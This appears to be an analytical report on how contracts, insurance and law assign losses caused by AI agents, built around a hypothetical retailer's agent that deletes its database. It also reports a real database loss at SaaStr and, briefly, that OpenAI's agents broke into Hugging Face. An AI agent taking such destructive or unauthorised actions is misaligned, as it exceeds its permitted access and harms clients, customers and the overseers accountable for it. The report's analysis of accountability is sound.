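Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that launched in October 2026, says it will both control the risk from its clients' AI agents and insure against it. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor finds every agent a client runs and measures the risk of each one. It checks every decision against the client's own rules and blocks any that break them. Whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, Harbor measures that agent's risk again. It insures the risk that remains after these controls.

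Like AIUC, Harbor argues that paying for losses gives it a reason to assess agents carefully. Harbor's argument is stronger in one respect, because Harbor could stop a deletion as it happens. Remeasuring an agent after each change would also detect a switch to a new model, which quarterly tests might miss for weeks.

The weak point is Harbor's ability to pay claims. Insurance Business reports that Harbor wants to put "its own money" behind the remaining risk, but Insurance Journal's account of the launch doesn't mention an insurer, limit or exclusions. Harbor has raised $10 million, and fourteen claims at the retailer's $750,000 limit would cost more than that, even if Harbor hadn't spent any of it. If Harbor relies on its own funds, a bad year could leave it unable to pay the damages it owes. If other insurers carry most of the risk, its clients are safer, but Harbor has less to lose from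 a poor decision. Klaimee, a rival that scores and insures agents, gets its insurance capacity through another firm, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*.

Harbor's control also depends on rules the client writes. If the retailer's rules allow its agent to delete databases, Harbor has no reason to block a deletion. Because the retailer expects Harbor to pay, it has less reason to tighten the rules.

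Giving Harbor the power to write them would create the opposite problem. Harbor pays for a deletion but not for a delay, so it would gain by blocking anything doubtful. Blocking an urgent price change on the busiest day of the year, for example, would cost the retailer sales. A good contract would make Harbor pay something for blocking harmless actions.

### Inside the contract

Suppose the retailer hires an operator to run its server agent for $10,000 a month. The contract would normally set measurable targets, called service levels, such as keeping the online shop available 99.9 percent of the time. That target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the operator misses it, the retailer gets a service credit, a discount on a later bill.

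A deletion that closed the shop for six hours would reduce that month's availability to 99.2 percent. A 10 percent credit would give the retailer $1,000 back. Many contracts make the credit the client's only remedy for a missed target. Availability is also a poor measure of an agent's judgement, since an agent could leak customer records all month without missing the target.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of the service. The security company CrowdStrike reports that it typically warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and its own online documentation. This is a promise of competent software, and a client can suffer a large loss even if the provider keeps it. Other clauses require the provider to take particular precautions. For example, the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, has a model contract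 for a managed service desk that requires the contractor to maintain a comprehensive information security programme.

The liability cap is the most the operator will pay in total, often a multiple of its fees. If the retailer's contract sets the cap at 12 months' fees, the operator pays no more than $120,000. The table compares this contract with one under which the operator pays half of every loss.

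| Size of loss | Operator pays, with the cap | Operator pays, with a half share |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $240,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| $1 million | $120,000 | $500,000 |
| $5 million | $120,000 | $2.5 million |

The operator pays for small mistakes in full, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. It has much less reason to prevent a disaster, because the cap limits what it pays. After the $1 million deletion, the retailer would bear $880,000 of the loss.

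Exclusions can reduce the payment further. Providers commonly refuse to pay for lost profits and other indirect losses. If $500,000 of the retailer's loss were missed sales and $400,000 were claims by its customers, a clause excluding both would leave only the $100,000 cost of rebuilding the data. Even a cap ten times as high would then not increase the payment.

The client has duties too, such as keeping backups, limiting access and reporting problems promptly. If it neglects them, the operator may refuse to pay. This gives the client a reason to stay careful, but after an accident the two companies may argue over whether it met its duties.

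### What the cap does to the operator's care

On the illustrative curve from the care model, the first dollar spent on care prevents $4 of expected loss. An operator that bears 12 percent of the loss would save only 48 cents by spending that dollar, so it spends nothing.

A real operator also fears losing the client. Suppose it earns a profit of $24,000 a year from the retailer and would lose three years of that profit after a deletion. If news of the deletion spread, the operator might lose the same amount from each of two similar clients.

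| What the operator stands to lose | Yearly spending on care | Risk of the $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| The cap alone: $120,000 | $0 | 20% |
| The cap and this client: $192,000 | $0 | 20% |
| The cap and three clients: $336,000 | $14,800 | 15% |
| Half the loss: $500,000 | $34,700 | 10% |
| The whole loss: $1 million | $69,300 | 5% |

In this example, the operator's reputation gives it more reason to be careful than the cap does. Reputation has this effect only if other clients hear about the accident, so a contract that requires both sides to keep quiet would weaken it.

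The half share would raise the retailer's fees. The operator would spend another $34,700 on care, and its expected payments would rise from $24,000 to $50,000 a year. To keep the same profit, it would have to charge about $15,060 a month. The retailer's own expected loss would fall from $176,000 to $50,000, so it would still be about $65,000 a year better off. However, its finance department would see the fee rise by half without seeing the accidents that the extra care had prevented.

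### Two companies, each relying on the other

That calculation assumes that only the operator can prevent the loss. In the earlier example of two-sided moral hazard, the retailer could restrict the agent's access and the operator could require approval. Each precaution cost $30,000 and cut the expected loss by $50,000, but when the retailer and operator split the loss equally, neither took its precaution.

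With the cap, the retailer bears 88 percent of the loss and the operator bears 12 percent. The retailer restricts access because doing so saves it $44,000. The operator doesn't require approval because that would save it only $6,000. If the operator's share rose to 50 percent, the retailer would stop restricting access and the operator still wouldn't require approval.

The companies can do better by assigning losses according to what went wrong. The clause suggested earlier would cancel the operator's promise to pay if the retailer gives the agent unrestricted access. The contract could also remove the cap if the operator lets a deletion through without approval. A company that skipped a $30,000 precaution would then risk bearing most of a $1 million loss. The logs record permissions and approvals, so they would usually show which company was at fault, but they would not show whether the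 person who clicked "approve" had read the command.

This is also why control and financial risk work best when the same party has both. An operator that can stop the agent at night but pays little for a deletion has no strong reason to employ night staff. If it pays for deletions but cannot change the agent's permissions, it is acting only as an insurer. Likewise, the retailer should bear the loss if the backups it chose to manage itself turn out to be useless.

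### Payment by result

Some service contracts base part of the payment on volume. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Council Agreement* for IT services, the vendor charges extra for each unit of service above an agreed baseline. Clients often like such terms because they can count the work they pay for.

Suppose the retailer pays $6 for each change the agent completes instead of a monthly fee. At 20,000 changes a year, the operator still earns $120,000. Dropping the approval step would let the agent complete another 4,000 changes and raise the yearly risk of the $1 million loss by five percentage points.

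| Effect on the operator of dropping approval | With the $120,000 cap | With a half share |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fees | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Extra expected payments | $6,000 | $25,000 |
| Gain or loss | $18,000 gain | $1,000 loss |

If each change is worth $8 to the retailer, it gains $8,000 from the extra work after paying for it, but its expected losses under the capped contract rise by $44,000. The operator's $18,000 gain therefore costs the retailer $36,000. Under the half share, the operator has only just enough reason to keep the approval step, and would drop it if that also saved anything on reviewers' wages.

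A fixed fee would remove the reward for haste, but it would also give the operator less reason to work quickly when speed is harmless. The retailer could instead hold back part of each payment for several months and keep it if the change causes damage.

EconoTimes lists results from Cognizant's use of Claude, including a 35 percent cut in a drug manufacturer's downtime and troubleshooting that took 10 to 15 minutes instead of 90 to 120. Another client's data sheets took about 15 minutes instead of weeks. Cognizant gave no measurement periods or methods, and none of these figures measures how often the agents made mistakes.

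### Clorox v. Cognizant

Cognizant also faces a lawsuit over an older kind of managed service. Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, paid Cognizant to run an IT service desk from 2013 to 2023. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel, staff were supposed to check callers' identities through a Clorox system before resetting a password, and to notify the right people afterwards.

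Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and got new login details without answering any security questions. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one of the complaint's partial transcripts, in which the caller says he has no password and a staff member offers to provide one. Clorox says the criminal called again that day and had the employee's multi-factor authentication reset too.

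Business Today (2025) reports that the $380 million Clorox wants includes more than $49 million spent on repairs, and that most of the rest is revenue lost when Clorox could not ship its products. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of mishandling the response and making the damage worse.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for a "narrow scope" of help-desk work and that it performed this work reasonably. In a statement to Cyber Daily, it also called Clorox's internal security system "inept" for failing to limit the attack. An operator of AI agents could similarly argue that it only ran the agent, while the client decided what the agent could access.

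The case is still open. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. The complaint also alleged breach of contract, bad faith and gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. Courts often refuse to apply a liability cap to gross negligence, so that claim could be worth a great deal if the contract has a cap. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because many important details are redacted from the public complaint (SecurityInfoWatch, *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing*).

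If Clorox's account is accurate, the case shows that a client may learn little by supervising the operator's managers. A Clorox manager held weekly meetings with Cognizant's team leaders, according to a report on CISO2CISO, and Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following the procedures. A few test calls from someone pretending to have lost a password would have been better evidence. The retailer could similarly test its operator by asking the agent to delete a database that holds nothing of value and seeing whether anyone objects.

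### Delta v. CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers, and CrowdStrike updates it remotely. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging that the company would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The following May, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that this allegation was enough for a claim of gross negligence to proceed, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports. She also let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had entered its computers without permission, but dismissed part of the fraud claim. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would justify a lawsuit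 if true.

CrowdStrike admits that the update was flawed but says its contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation. Its lawyer expects Delta to lose or to recover at most a few million dollars, the Australian outlet 2LT reports. A $5 million payment would cover 1 percent of Delta's net loss. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026.

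The cap probably doesn't explain the faulty update. Testing the update on one computer would have cost almost nothing, so even a company that expected to pay only 1 percent of the damage had good reason to do so. CrowdStrike also had its reputation and thousands of other customers to protect. The cap matters more for expensive precautions, such as releasing every update slowly and keeping engineers ready to reverse it.

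Delta could also affect the size of the loss. Other airlines recovered faster, and the US Department of Transportation investigated why but later closed its inquiry. Delta's chief executive said the airline depended more heavily on Windows than its rivals and that CrowdStrike had offered little beyond free consulting. CrowdStrike replied that its own chief executive had offered help and got no response, according to Fortune (2024). If CrowdStrike had been certain to pay for every cancelled flight, Delta would have had less reason to build a system that recovers quickly.

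CrowdStrike reports that it has offered settlements to certain customers over the incident. It says the offers are too small to matter to its accounts and that insurance will cover them entirely. Its other costs from the incident, after insurance, were still $18.1 million in the quarter to April 2026.

Customers' own insurance has also covered losses. United Airlines says seven of its cyber insurers paid for its losses from the same outage. It is suing the eighth, Homesite, for a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

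An insurer that has paid a client can sometimes sue the provider to get its money back, which lawyers call subrogation. A 2026 ruling by Delaware's highest court in a case against the software company Blackbaud made such claims easier to pursue. One lawyer told Law360 that software companies might have to insure all their clients' losses, at a prohibitive cost. According to the article, providers will probably respond both by rewriting their contracts to limit such claims and by making their systems less likely to fail for many clients at once. The contract changes would shift losses back to clients and their insurers.

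### Guarantees that an insurer backs

Some managed security services include a guarantee that pays cash. In CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete service, the company's staff watch for attacks and respond to them. CrowdStrike offers Falcon Complete customers a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, subject to conditions. It reports that neither this warranty nor its other indemnities have cost it a material amount.

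That record could mean that the service works or that the conditions rule out most claims. CrowdStrike has also bought insurance to reduce what it might owe under the warranty, so the company that controls the defences has less of its own money at risk. An operator of AI agents could likewise insure its half share of the retailer's loss. If it insured the whole $500,000 at a price that didn't depend on its precautions, it would have no more reason to pay for a night shift than an operator that had promised nothing.

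A retailer comparing guarantees should therefore ask how much the operator would pay from its own funds. The retailer also needs to know that the operator can pay, so the best arrangement may be for the operator to pay the first few hundred thousand dollars of each loss itself and insure the rest.

### People who take the blame

Operators often advertise that a person supervises the agent. How much that person can do depends on the workload. An operator that served 30 clients like the retailer would handle 600,000 changes a year, or about 2,400 each working day. One reviewer approving them all in an eight-hour shift would have about 12 seconds for each.

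If a harmful deletion got through, the log would record that the reviewer had approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little real control, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

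One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then made fatal mistakes. Much of the later discussion was about those mistakes, although years of automated flight had left pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

The Clorox case only partly fits the idea. If the allegations are true, the service-desk staff had real control over the outcome, because they could have asked for an employee number. But a few low-ranking employees are the most visible culprits in the transcripts, which don't include the people who trained them, set their targets and checked their work.

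Scapegoating a reviewer also gives an operator less reason to take care. Dismissing one reviewer costs far less than hiring ten more, though it leaves the next reviewer with the same 12 seconds. If clients accept the dismissal as a remedy, the operator keeps business it would otherwise have lost.

Contracts can put the client in the same position. Vercel and Cognition already expect customers to review what their AI produces. A retailer that signed a contract requiring such reviews but gave no one enough time to do them would accept the blame without gaining any protection.

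The operator and the retailer can test whether human oversight works without waiting for an accident. They could regularly add harmless, fake deletion commands to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer stops. A low score would usually mean the operator should hire more reviewers or send each of them fewer commands. The contract could make the score a service level, so the operator pays for poor supervision even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

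## Who stays legally responsible after the contracts are signed

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after the trip.

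In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another.

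The decision is well known but narrow. It binds no other court, and it did not make Air Canada liable for every mistake its chatbot might make. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had given him no information about how the chatbot worked that might have led him to a different finding.

### Duties that stay with the company

Moffatt could hold Air Canada responsible without knowing whether it had built or bought the chatbot. A company can pay someone else to perform its duty, but it can transfer the duty itself only if the person it owes agrees. The invented retailer's customers never agreed to seek refunds from the vendor of its AI agent instead.

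When an agent harms a stranger, outsourcing can sometimes move legal responsibility as well as cost. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but a company that hires an independent contractor often isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, though courts make exceptions, such as for unusually dangerous work. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest that courts could extend the rule for employers to AI agents acting on behalf of users. Three of the paper's seven authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research laboratory. Under that rule, a retailer that ran its own agent would be liable to an injured visitor, while one that hired a managed operator might be able to argue that the operator is liable instead.

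In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since January 2026, added this rule as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) shows that Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the wording is broad enough to cover an agent that deletes a database.

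California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it changes less than it may appear to. The legislature's analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which that defence had succeeded. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the blame belongs to others. An agent vendor can still argue, for example, that the retailer gave the agent an administrator's password.

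European banks work under a stricter version of the same principle. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys computing services from another company remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. It must keep a register of these contracts and plan how it would leave a supplier that runs an important function. For such functions, the contract must give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier.

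In ordinary outsourcing, a company can remain responsible for work it cannot check. This model addresses that weakness because a supplier that wants European banks as customers has to grant them inspection rights. An agent vendor might refuse the same rights to a small retailer.

### What Europe's product rules leave out

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

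"Manufacturer" includes a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand and one that builds an agent for its own use. A retailer that wrote its own server agent could therefore be liable as a manufacturer.

But only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. The retailer therefore cannot claim for its sales database. Shoppers cannot claim for undelivered orders either, because a loss of money alone does not count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

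Suppose instead that the retailer prints photographs, and the agent deletes family albums that customers had stored with the retailer. The customers could claim against the agent vendor, and no contract could limit what the vendor owes them. They might also claim against the model provider as the maker of a defective component.

However, the ban on limits protects only the injured person. If an agent vendor compensates that person and then seeks reimbursement from the model provider, the provider can still rely on a liability cap in the contract between them. The vendor could therefore owe the full amount and recover very little of it.

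In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the providers had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. In July 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal, and it published the formal notice that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

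Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the idea of an AI liability law in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and does not give victims a general right to compensation.

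### Following the $400,000

The deletion left the retailer owing its customers $400,000, which they can claim from the retailer. Suppose it pays them and then tries to recover the money from the agent vendor, which it pays $60,000 a year. The vendor pays its model provider $900,000 a year to serve all its clients, and has copied its contract terms from the provider's.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are a realistic model for both contracts. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate or free of errors. The terms exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data, and cap any other liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Both limits apply even to negligence. For trial features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less.

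| Claim | Amount claimed | Most it could recover | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against the retailer | $400,000 | $400,000 | Nothing, if the retailer is solvent |
| Retailer against the agent vendor | $400,000 | $60,000 | A year's fees |
| Agent vendor against the model provider | $60,000 | $60,000 | What the vendor itself had to pay |

The retailer must pay at least $340,000 of the bill and may well have to pay all of it, because the vendor can argue that the money owed to customers is an indirect loss, or one that followed from lost data. Anything the retailer recovered for its own $600,000 loss would also count toward the same $60,000 cap.

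The provider's cap of $900,000 does not matter at the last step, because the vendor's low cap stops most of the loss from reaching the provider. Even if the provider's model chose the destructive command, the provider would pay at most $60,000 of a $1 million loss.

Customers could try to sue the vendor or model provider directly, since they never agreed to any cap. But American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. Other kinds of claim may do better. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million over an AI-generated search result that falsely reported that a state's attorney general was suing the installer.

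Anthropic's customers must, with some exceptions, defend it against outsiders' claims related to data the customers supplied. So if the retailer's customers sued Anthropic directly over what its model did with the vendor's data, the vendor might have to pay for Anthropic's defence.

Other companies' terms also put the duty to supervise on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf and for oversight suited to the possible consequences. Replit publishes a table of responsibilities under which the customer reviews the agent's code and approves sensitive actions. It advises treating each approval as "a real review, not a click-through".

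Replit's table also makes Replit responsible for backing up the databases it manages, which would have mattered to SaaStr in July 2025. But accepting that task doesn't mean promising to pay if it goes wrong. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, Replit's general terms of service cap its liability at the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. Business customers have a separate agreement.

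Weil and colleagues expect liability for an AI system's own failures to fall mostly on developers and providers. Users would share liability if they knew, or should have known, that the system was inadequate for the task. This may be right for claims by injured third parties, but standard contracts between businesses shift most of the loss back to the deployer.

### Why a copyright promise does not help

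Model providers offer one generous indemnity. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers if a third party claims that their use of the model's output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic's yearly liability cap does not apply to this promise.

Suppose the retailer used Anthropic's model directly to make a picture for its website, and the picture closely resembled a photographer's work. If the photographer sued and won $400,000, Anthropic could owe the whole amount. It would owe nothing under the same promise for $400,000 of lost orders, because the shoppers don't allege that anyone infringed their intellectual property.

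Even the copyright promise has conditions. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features, which gives the customer a reason to keep using them. Anthropic's excludes claims arising from combining its services with other companies' technology, as agent vendors routinely do. Because the promise covers only the provider's own customer, a retailer that buys through an agent vendor needs a separate promise from the vendor.

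One reason to treat the two risks differently is that different parties control them. The provider chose the training data, which a customer has no practical way to inspect, while the deployer usually decides what an agent can delete. This is a fair reason to make the retailer answer for careless permissions, but it does not explain why the provider should pay so little when its model makes a bad choice within sensible permissions.

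### Proving whose fault it was

Even if the retailer negotiates a better contract, it still has to prove that the vendor was at fault, and the records it needs are spread among several companies.

| Record | What it can settle | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, agent and instructions | Whether someone changed the agent just before the deletion | Agent vendor and model provider |
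| Permissions | Who allowed the agent to reach the live database and backups | Retailer and cloud host |
| Log of actions | Which command ran, with which password or token, and what prompted it | Agent vendor and cloud host |
| Approvals | Whether a person saw the command, and how long they had to read it | Retailer or managed operator |

No single record is enough to establish who is responsible. The log might show that the agent deleted the database after a person approved the command, which suggests that the retailer is responsible. But if the approval screen had described the command as "clean up unused storage", the vendor would share the blame. The version history might also show that the vendor had changed the screen's wording two days earlier.

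After an accident, the model provider may hold some of the best evidence. Anthropic's service-specific terms let the company keep the inputs and outputs of certain models for safety reviews, even if it had otherwise agreed not to store them. The clause does not entitle the customer to a copy.

When records are missing, the loss tends to stay with whoever bore it first. The retailer's customers can prove their claim with little more than a receipt, but to pass the loss on, the retailer has to reconstruct what happened inside software it did not write. The retailer also had to accept the other companies' standard terms.

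Suppose the retailer has persuaded the vendor to pay the full $400,000 if the vendor's fault caused the deletion. With complete logs, the retailer has a 75 percent chance of proving fault, so it would recover $300,000 on average. With incomplete logs, its chance falls to 20 percent and its average recovery to $80,000. After such a deletion, the vendor therefore pays $220,000 less on average if its logs are incomplete.

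A clause that presumes the vendor is at fault unless it produces complete logs would reverse this incentive. The vendor would then pay $400,000 without logs and an average of $300,000 with them. The retailer should have to produce its own records of permissions and approvals on the same terms. Both would benefit from storing copies where the agent cannot alter them.

Courts sometimes apply a similar rule. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal the relevant pages, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure.

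Under the revised European directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the person shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. The presumptions would help the customers who lost their family albums but not the retailer, because companies cannot claim under the directive.

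### Legal protection in return for a certificate

Some proposals would spare careful companies this kind of lawsuit. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. The first draft would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

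The policy writer Dean Ball considers two bargains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*. In one, developers would accept a central regulator, possibly a private one, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the other, companies that met recognised best practices would be safe from lawsuits, and a start-up with a different approach could rely on insurance instead. Ball argues that courts struggle to define reasonable care for software developers, so a standard set beforehand would tell companies what they have to do.

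Under a fault-based rule, a company that took reasonable care should not be liable, even without a certificate. The main effect of the certificate is therefore that a certifier sets the standard of care before an accident, rather than a court setting it afterwards. Whether this makes agents safer depends on how high the certifier sets the standard and what the company would have done without it.

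Suppose, on the care model's illustrative curve, that the certificate requires $43,800 of care a year and removes all liability for a $1 million loss. The table compares a vendor that could pay the whole loss with one that has only $400,000 in assets. Without certification, both would be liable for every loss.

| | Vendor that can pay in full | Vendor with $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Care without the certificate | $69,300 | $23,500 |
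| Care with the certificate | $43,800 | $43,800 |
| Risk without the certificate | 5% | 12.5% |
| Risk with the certificate | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Victims' expected unpaid loss without it | $0 | $75,000 |
| Victims' expected unpaid loss with it | $83,300 | $83,300 |

Supporters are right that the poorer vendor becomes more careful, because it has to meet the standard. But the richer vendor cuts its care by more than a third, as critics argue, and would pay up to $75,500 a year for the arrangement. Victims are worse off on average in both cases. The poorer vendor causes fewer accidents, but its victims no longer receive the $400,000 it could have paid them.

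The example also assumes that the certifier checks whether companies take the care it requires. If a company could pass with well-written policies alone, it would buy immunity without becoming safer.

A weaker version would presume that a certified company had been careful, but let victims prove otherwise. This gives the company some reason to stay careful after the audit, provided victims can get the logs. A scheme could also protect the company only for versions of the agent the certifier had tested, so that deploying an untested new model would end the protection.

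Ball prefers to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A provider might promise a florist millions of dollars in compensation, but offer a hospital much less. In exchange for taking part, AI companies would be shielded from lawsuits outside the contract. One reader objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes injured people who have no contract with it. Ball would have the contracts include compensation for such people, but the two parties to each contract would decide how much.

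### What each rule leads an insurer to pay for

Under a fault-based rule, a vendor's insurer pays only if the vendor was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays for any covered loss the vendor's agent caused. The liability rule therefore affects how the insurer divides its spending between lawyers and engineers.

Suppose each accident leads to a $400,000 claim, and that under a fault-based rule the claimant has a 50 percent chance of winning. Another $40,000 of legal work would reduce that chance to 30 percent. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the same legal work could only reduce the size of the award, saving $20,000. The insurer could also pay for a precaution that cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 5 to 2 percent.

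| | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's gain per accident from the legal work, after its cost | $40,000 | $20,000 loss |
| Insurer's cost per accident with its best choice | $160,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $4,800 | $12,000 |

If the precaution costs $8,000 a year, the insurer will pay for it under strict liability but will hire lawyers instead under the fault-based rule. It will also care about what the records reveal, as cyber insurers do when they have lawyers oversee an investigation to keep its findings confidential.

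The comparison slightly understates what the precaution is worth to the insurer under the fault-based rule. If a court would expect the precaution, having it also helps the vendor win the case, so it is worth more than $4,800. The insurer has good reason to pay for precautions that courts recognise, such as tested backups, but less reason to develop new ones. Strict liability rewards anything that prevents accidents, including running fewer agents.

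Weil and colleagues favour strict liability for some AI harms. Insurers would recover its higher cost through premiums, and vendors would pass much of that on to their customers. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that strict liability could therefore leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. In an abstract posted by the torts scholar Christopher Robinette, he points out that many victims already have health or other insurance. Strict liability would make them pay for a second layer of insurance through higher prices, and the extra safety might not be worth the extra cost.

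His objection is strongest for injuries that people commonly insure against and weaker for the retailer's customers, few of whom are insured against a shop losing their orders. The European directive also reduces the duplication by letting an insurer that has paid an injured person take over the claim against the manufacturer. The claimant must still prove a defect or benefit from a presumption of one, so the manufacturer's insurer would have some reason to spend money arguing that the agent was as safe as people could expect.

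## Losses too large or too widely shared for ordinary insurance

The premiums worked out so far assume that a deletion at one retailer doesn't make a deletion at another more likely. If so, an insurer with thousands of customers can predict its yearly claims quite well. But if those customers all run the same faulty model, their claims may arrive together. Insurers call the risk that one event causes claims from many policyholders accumulation risk.

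### Why selling more policies may not help

Suppose an insurer sells n similar policies. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly claim on one policy, which measures how far the claim typically strays from its average. Let r be the correlation between the claims on any two policies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of total claims adds up s² for each of the n policies and rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average claim:

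s√(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. With 10,000 policies, the result is 0.01s if r is 0 and about 0.10s if r is 0.01. A correlation too small to notice between two customers therefore makes the insurer's average claim ten times as uncertain, and growing to a million policies would barely reduce that uncertainty.

If an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 5 percent yearly chance of a $750,000 claim, it expects to pay $375 million a year. To cover claims two standard deviations above that, it needs another $33 million of capital if the claims are unrelated, but $329 million if the correlation between any two retailers' claims (r) is 0.01. If investors want a 10 percent return on the additional $296 million, correlation adds about $3,000 to the cost of each policy, or 8 percent of expected claims. The accumulation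 loading of 1.08 in the earlier premium could have come from a calculation like this.

The standard deviation can still understate the danger of a rare, very large loss. Suppose each agent has a 5 percent risk of deleting its database in an ordinary year, but once in 250 years a bad model update makes 40 percent of the agents do so. The correlation between two retailers' losses is then almost exactly 0.01. Yet in the bad year the insurer owes $3 billion, or five years of premiums at the earlier price of $60,000. Even with the $329 million of extra capital, it would be more than $2 billion short.

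### What the agents share

Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together hold over 80 percent of the market. Three cloud hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking. These market shares don't measure how many agents would fail together, and nobody systematically tracks that number.

If the 10,000 retailers were divided equally among three providers, each with its own 1-in-250 chance of a bad update, the insurer's bill in a bad year would fall from $3 billion to about $1.25 billion, but bad years would come about three times as often. An insurer can limit how many customers it accepts from each provider, but if there are only three large providers, it cannot spread its customers across more.

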